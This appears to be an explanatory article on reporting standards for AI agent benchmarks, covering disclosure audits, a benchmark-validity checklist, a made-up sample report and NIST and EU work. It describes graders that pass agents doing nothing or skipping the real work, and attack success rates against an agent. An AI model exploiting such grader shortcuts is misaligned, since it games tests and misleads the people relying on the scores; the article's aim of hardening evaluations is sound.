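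*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shortening tests combined. The article's own figures make this doubtful for agent benchmarks, where running only selected tasks already saves at least half the cost. The claim is more plausible for tests such as PaperBench, for which the article describes no general way to shorten the work.

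Logs also let evaluators correct a grading mistake without running the agent again. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show when this is possible:

- If the first number changes, agents have to repeat their runs, because the tasks or the agents' resources have changed.
- If the second number changes, evaluators only have to regrade the saved runs.
- If the third number changes, the existing results still count.

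Version 4.0 changed the resources and removed eight tasks, so it needed new runs.

Sharing results doesn't remove the cost of the first test, and old logs don't show how an agent handles new conditions, such as reworded requests, so someone still has to run those tests. Reusing a result also means reusing any mistake in it. HAL's team spent about $1,000 on τ-bench runs before discovering leaked answers in its scaffold, and it needed the full logs to find them, so sharing only the scores would have spread the error.

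### Common interfaces

A common interface saves engineering time rather than computing power. A developer can connect an agent once through HAL's single function and run it on many benchmarks. The agent can keep its own prompts, tools and way of calling the model.

Using one interface for all models can lower their accuracy. Many providers accept requests in an older format that OpenAI introduced, so evaluators can switch models easily, but the format doesn't support every model's features. MiniMax reports that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on τ-bench through its own interface, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. HAL used the older interface for OpenAI's models, so some of those models' scores may be too low.

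Evaluators can keep most of the benefit by standardizing how agents connect to the benchmark while letting each agent call its model through the developer's own interface. But they would then have to maintain a separate model connection for each developer, which a common format was meant to avoid.

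## What a shared reporting standard would require

A team can reuse another team's result only if it can tell how that team ran the evaluation. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores were about ten points apart for nominally the same model. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't decide which score to cite. The two teams had used different scaffolds, and the maintainers of the official scaffold had since moved its version label, so it was hard to tell which version had been used.

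### What benchmark papers leave out

To see how common the problem is, Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and the other four are older sets of fixed questions or short programming problems. The audit covers five fields:

- Benchmark identity: the version, the subset of tasks and the version of the grader
- Scaffold: its version, prompt, tools, stopping rule and container (the packaged software environment it runs in)
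- Inference settings: the model, provider, temperature, number of attempts per task and date of the run
- Cost: tokens, tool calls, time and dollars
- Failures: how many there were of each kind, and on which tasks

Each field scores 1 if the paper and its public code disclose it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all. The table shows the averages.

| Field | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
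|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

SWE-bench and GAIA tied for the lowest score, at 0.20. AgentBench scored highest of the agent benchmarks, at 0.70, partly because its paper has a table with counts of how runs ended in each environment.

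No agent paper got full marks for its scaffold, mainly because none identified its container exactly. Several gave a tag, a label that the maintainers can later attach to different software. A digest is safer because it is calculated from the container's contents and changes whenever they do. The date of the run also matters because a provider can start serving a new model under an old name.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi report that none of the eight agent papers disclosed the cost of running the models, but they would have missed any costs given only in the full text of two of them, OSWorld and MLE-bench. They read just the abstract and code repository for those two because a web version of each paper had failed to load. AgentBench's paper gave the number of model calls, which they decided was not enough to count as disclosing the cost.

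The comparison with older benchmarks is weaker still. One older paper got full marks for reporting the computing power and emissions of training, while SWE-bench's paper got zero even though it reports the training time of one of its models. The scaffold field, which the older benchmarks don't have, slightly raises the agent average, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it pulls the average down. Without that field, the average would be 0.36.

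A single auditor scored each paper once, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept that a second auditor could reasonably change two or three of the scores. Their text and table also disagree on AgentBench's score for benchmark identity. The audit is good evidence that these papers leave out details a reader would need, but its averages are rough, and it doesn't show what developers disclose today when they report results on these benchmarks.

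The auditor found omissions but no false statements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore think software should record the details automatically. They wrote patches of about 30 lines each that make two open-source agents save a record at the end of every run.

### Checking the benchmark before the agent

A perfect record of a run is of little use if the grader is wrong. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, therefore start with the benchmark. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist has one part on reporting and two on validity:

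- Task validity: an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the ability the task is meant to test.
- Outcome validity: the grader passes a run if, and only if, the agent solved the task.

Of ten popular benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. On SWE-Lancer, which sets freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated accuracy by 31 percentage points because its automatically generated tests missed errors.

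A standard could require every benchmark to publish the score of an agent that returns only empty responses, which costs almost nothing to measure. Such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, compared with about 35% for the GPT-4o agent. Some of the tasks ask for something the airline's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct result for those tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes them.

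Many of the checklist's other items also take little work. Builders should clear leftover data before each task, keep the answers where the agent can't reach them, and run a known solution to confirm that the task is solvable. They should also check trial runs for odd patterns. Easy tasks that agents fail may be impossible, and if agents pass only the hard tasks, those may contain a shortcut. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, cut its overestimate of accuracy by 33 percentage points.

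Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published similar advice in November 2026. In the guide, Ghosh and colleagues recommend testing an evaluation before running any model on it, according to Park's Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026). In their example, an agent has to analyse light spectra from graphene samples by fitting curves to the peaks. They wrote a script that skipped the fitting and only read the height of each peak. The script got the expected final ratio in all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. They then added a check on the fitted values.

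The same example shows why a report should sort failures by type. Of the 13 runs that gpt-oss-120b failed, 11 produced no results file and only two failed because of a bad fit. Someone who saw only the score might have tried to improve the model's physics when the more urgent problem was getting it to save its work.

In *How to Create a Benchmark*, Steunebrink (2026) focuses more on choosing tasks, which should have real business or industrial value, come from experts in the field and be about as hard as the best agents can manage. Steunebrink also recommends testing the grader with control submissions and comparing automated judges with human ones before relying on them.

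### Describing the agent

The audit's scaffold field covers the basics, but Zhang and colleagues want much more detail. They propose attaching a "Harness Card" to every result (harness is their word for the scaffold), with seven headings:

| Heading | What the developer describes |
|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, and its limits on steps and resources |
| Tools | The tools, their descriptions and how they report errors |
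| Context | What the scaffold keeps in the prompt, shortens or stores in memory |
| Scheduling | The control loop and the rules for retrying |
| Observability | What the scaffold logs |
| Verification | How the scaffold checks the agent's work |
| Governance | Permissions, and the points where a person has to approve an action |

A reader can compare two such cards to see whether a difference in score might come from the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues would also like reports to include how often an agent recovers from an error, how much relevant information stays in its prompt, and how many steps pass before the model receives feedback that something went wrong. They did not measure any of these in their own experiment, so it would be too early to require them.

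Reports should also state time limits. Ghosh and colleagues cite an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in which switching from OpenAI's Codex scaffold to one called Terminus-2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 percentage points. The gap shrank when agents had more time per task, so the time limit caused part of it.

OpenAI says the choice of scaffold should depend on what the evaluator wants to claim. To show what a system can do at its best, the evaluator should use the strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably choose, report its tools, budget, token use, cost and time, and explain why it is credible. This explanation would be a useful addition to the Harness Card, because even a full description of a scaffold doesn't explain why the evaluator chose it.

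### Where the proposals agree and conflict

A bare average isn't enough under any of these proposals, and most call for logs or a breakdown of failures. Their biggest gap is security and privacy. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's record has no field for either, so a report could get a perfect disclosure score even if nobody had tested the agent against attacks. The Harness Card covers permissions, but a list of permissions doesn't show whether the agent follows hidden instructions.

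The proposals conflict on three points. The first is how much to publish. Hiding a benchmark's tasks keeps them out of training data but makes it harder for outsiders to find faults. Ghosh and colleagues suggest keeping the tasks private while publishing the evaluation harness, the grading method and the reasons behind the task design. This is a sensible compromise, but a trusted outsider would still need to see the tasks, because people could find the wrong answers in τ-bench's key only by reading them.

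Outside checks matter because few results have had any. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study of evaluation records which found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one source. Artificial Analysis says that tests that are private or have withheld answers make up 60% of version 5 of its index.

Recommendations also conflict on whether a benchmark should change after its release. Zhu and colleagues want builders to freeze the test environment when they release a benchmark and to avoid live websites, so that later results stay comparable. Steunebrink describes this as a trade-off and also wants tasks near the limit of what agents can do, which means replacing tasks as agents improve. Both goals are reasonable if everyone reports the benchmark's version with each result and nobody compares scores across versions.

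Finally, some evaluators would put every model in the same scaffold. Zhang and colleagues accept this for comparing models but argue that a general standard should require evaluators to disclose their scaffold rather than all use the same one. They admit that disclosure may not stop a developer from picking whichever scaffold makes its model look best. A report could limit this by including the number of scaffolds and settings the developer tried before choosing one.

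### A sample report

The table combines these proposals with the measures of cost, reliability, security and privacy described earlier. Its example is an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. The agent and all names and numbers in the table are made up.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | ShopDesk 2.1, all 200 tasks, grader 2.1.3; a do-nothing agent passes 6% |
| Model | Example-4, version of October 14, 2026, through the developer's own service |
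| Dates of the runs | November 3 to 5, 2026 |
| Scaffold | DeskLoop 1.8.2, full prompt attached; shortens the history after 60,000 tokens and retries failed calls twice; chosen from three scaffolds on separate tasks |
| Container | Digest attached; 4 processors and 16 GB of memory |
| Tools | 9, including 4 that can change the database; a person must approve refunds over $200 |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, medium reasoning effort |
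| Budget per run | 40 steps, 300,000 tokens and 10 minutes |
| Number of runs | 5 per task, 1,000 in total; the team replaced 7 runs that a provider outage had interrupted |
| Accuracy | 812 of 1,000 runs (81.2%); 95% confidence interval from 76.9% to 85.5% |
| Repeated success | 128 tasks solved on all 5 runs, 14 never solved |
| Reworded requests | 145 of 200 runs succeeded (72.5%) |
| Average tokens per run | 12,000 uncached input, 90,000 cached input, 4,000 output |
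| Prices on November 3, 2026 | $2.00, $0.20 and $10.00 per million tokens, in the same order |
| Cost | $0.082 per run, $0.101 per solved task |
| Latency | Median 41 seconds, 95th percentile 190 seconds, with 20 runs at a time |
| Fixed attacks | 40 tasks paired with 10 attacker goals: 6 of 400 attacks succeeded (1.5%), and the agent finished the user's task in 268 (67%) |
| Adaptive attacks | Same pairs, up to 10 attempts each: attackers succeeded in 52 of 400 (13%) |
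| Privacy | 212 of 1,930 possible forbidden disclosures (11.0%) |
| Failures | 106 wrong results, 31 tool errors, 22 over budget, 14 endless loops, 9 environment faults, 6 refusals |
| Logs | All runs, encrypted, with the result for each task; two people checked 50 passes and 50 failures, and found 2 undeserved passes and 3 wrongly failed runs |

A reader can update the cost when prices change. If the price of output halved, a run would cost $0.024 for uncached input, $0.018 for cached input and $0.020 for output, or $0.062 in total.

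If the team had treated all 1,000 runs as independent despite the repeats, the confidence interval would have been a little over half as wide, and the score would have looked more precise than it is.

Checking the logs shows roughly how far the grader can be trusted. If 4% of all passes were undeserved and 6% of all failures were really successes, the agent solved about 791 of the 1,000 runs, or 79.1%. This estimate is very uncertain because only 100 runs were checked, but it is more useful than not reporting the grader's mistakes at all.

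The report also gives a buyer reasons to hesitate that aren't visible in the accuracy score alone. Attackers who could adapt and retry succeeded in almost nine times as many cases as the fixed attacks did, and rewording requests lowered the agent's score by almost nine percentage points. The report can't show how much of the 81.2% comes from the scaffold, because it covers only one combination of model and scaffold.

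If a team hasn't run a test, the entry should read "not tested", because readers could take a blank to mean that the agent had no problem. The entries should also be available as a file with fixed field names, so that a program can check that none are missing. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's program does this check, but it would accept a temperature of 999, and no such program could verify that a plausible number was true.

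### Work at standards bodies

NIST has come closest to an official standard for reporting. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks of language models and agents. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The public could comment until March 31.

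Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which shares several authors with the reliability study, says the draft already suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for each task and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. According to the comment, the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment calls for repeated runs to be a basic requirement and for reports to give separate scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It also calls for claims to state whether the agent will act alone or have a person check its work, because 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but far too low for an agent that issues refunds unsupervised.

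Earlier that month, in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the same group asked NIST to standardize reliability tests, help assure benchmark quality and write separate guidance for fields such as healthcare and finance.

NIST's other work covers parts of the problem:

- AI 800-3, from February 2026, proposes statistical models that often measure the uncertainty of benchmark scores more precisely. NIST demonstrated them on 22 language models and three benchmarks, none of which tests agents.
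- An initiative on standards for agents includes ways to identify them and control what they can access. In April, NIST (2026) also listed research on measuring and evaluating agents among its activities.
- A framework published as a draft in August helps organizations design their own tests, including tests of agents, according to the American National Standards Institute, or ANSI (2026).
- A new programme tests models on data they have not seen, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports. It begins with models that process images and text.

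The August framework could make results harder to compare, since each organization would build a different test. A common report format would be especially useful then, because readers could at least see how the tests differed.

Governments also work on evaluation through NAAIMES, an international network whose members include Canada, France, Singapore and the EU. In July the network published guidance for outside evaluators on how to choose, run and debug evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's ISED in the network's series, says that reports should contain enough information for readers to understand, trust and responsibly use the results.

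The Princeton comment quotes a definition of reliability from a 2022 vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and NIST's draft takes its definition of robustness from the same document. But a shared definition doesn't specify how many runs an evaluator should do. Standards from ISO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

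An agent benchmark could handle the dispute over scaffolds by having two rankings, one with a fixed scaffold and another in which developers use their own. The MLPerf benchmarks, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, have a similar split. They compare how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Entrants in the closed division have to use equivalent models so that readers can compare the hardware, while those in the open division can change the model.

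### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. Their providers must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The article also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness.

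This gives the law more force than NIST's drafts, but it doesn't create a common report. Article 15 names no metric or number of runs, so two providers could state accuracies that nobody can compare. The article probably wouldn't cover the invented refund agent, since handling refunds isn't normally a high-risk use. Voluntary standards can still gain legal effect under the Act, because companies that follow officially recognized European standards are presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover.

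### Voluntary norms or official rules

A benchmark's maintainers could start without waiting for any of these bodies. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that a leaderboard accept a record with each score and show which fields the developer has filled in. The leaderboard could also group results that share a benchmark version and scaffold, so readers can see which ones are comparable. The maintainers could change the format within weeks if it proved flawed.

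If a reporting standard is voluntary, developers can leave out whatever makes their agent look bad. Leaderboard operators can reject incomplete entries, but they have no power over a company that publishes scores only in its own announcements. Buyers have more influence over such a company because they can require a full report in their contracts. A regulator can require disclosure from everyone, but it is slower to correct mistakes.

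One objection to any standard, voluntary or official, is that it could lock in poor metrics. For example, both Princeton submissions cite the reliability study's preprint, which originally used a formula that gave any task with mixed results an outcome consistency of zero. If NIST had copied that formula into a standard, evaluators might have had to keep using it after the researchers corrected it.

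A standard can best guard against changes in measures by specifying which data to report instead of which formulas to use. If a report lists the result of every run, anyone can calculate pass^k, the corrected consistency score or a measure invented later. Similarly, token counts let readers recalculate cost when prices change. The standard might still have to name a few headline measures, but replacing one would not require new runs.

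A report format can describe results on private or changing tasks as well as on published ones. The objection that developers will train their agents to do well on any published test is therefore much weaker against a report format than against an official list of tasks, where it is a strong argument. Private tasks create a trust problem, since the evaluator may not want to reveal the tasks and the developer may not want to hand over the model. According to Park, Google DeepMind has tried a "double-blind" method that runs the test inside secure hardware, where neither side can see the other's material.

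Developers could also game the report itself, for instance by running the benchmark ten times and reporting only the best five runs. Logs can't reveal runs the developer never submitted. An outside evaluator could catch this by rerunning a random sample of tasks in the same container, but only if the report identifies the exact container and model.

The cost of testing is the most serious objection for small teams. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on a comparison that mostly used one run per task. Disclosure alone costs very little, because software can save the settings, tokens and times of runs a team is already doing, but extra tests cost money. The sample report needs 1,000 ordinary runs, 200 with reworded requests, 400 with fixed attacks and up to 4,000 with adaptive ones. All 5,600 runs would cost about $460 at $0.082 each. At $1.84 each, the average in Kapoor and colleagues'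 study, they would cost about $10,300, compared with $368 for a single run of each task. These figures exclude the cost of the attacking model and the people who check the logs.

Shared services can remove some of the work. In *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, Rogge and Jibbscript (2026) tested six open models on an engineering benchmark entirely on Hugging Face's computers and stored the logs there too. A small team could do the same without its own machines, although somebody still has to pay for the computing.

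A standard could also require fewer tests when the stakes are lower. Every report would include the settings, costs, failures and logs of the team's runs. Repeated runs and adaptive attacks would be compulsory only for agents that can do serious damage, for example by moving money or deleting files. A student testing a new scaffold could publish a valid report from one run per task, with "not tested" beside the security and privacy entries. A bank reading a report like that would know to ask its supplier for more testing.
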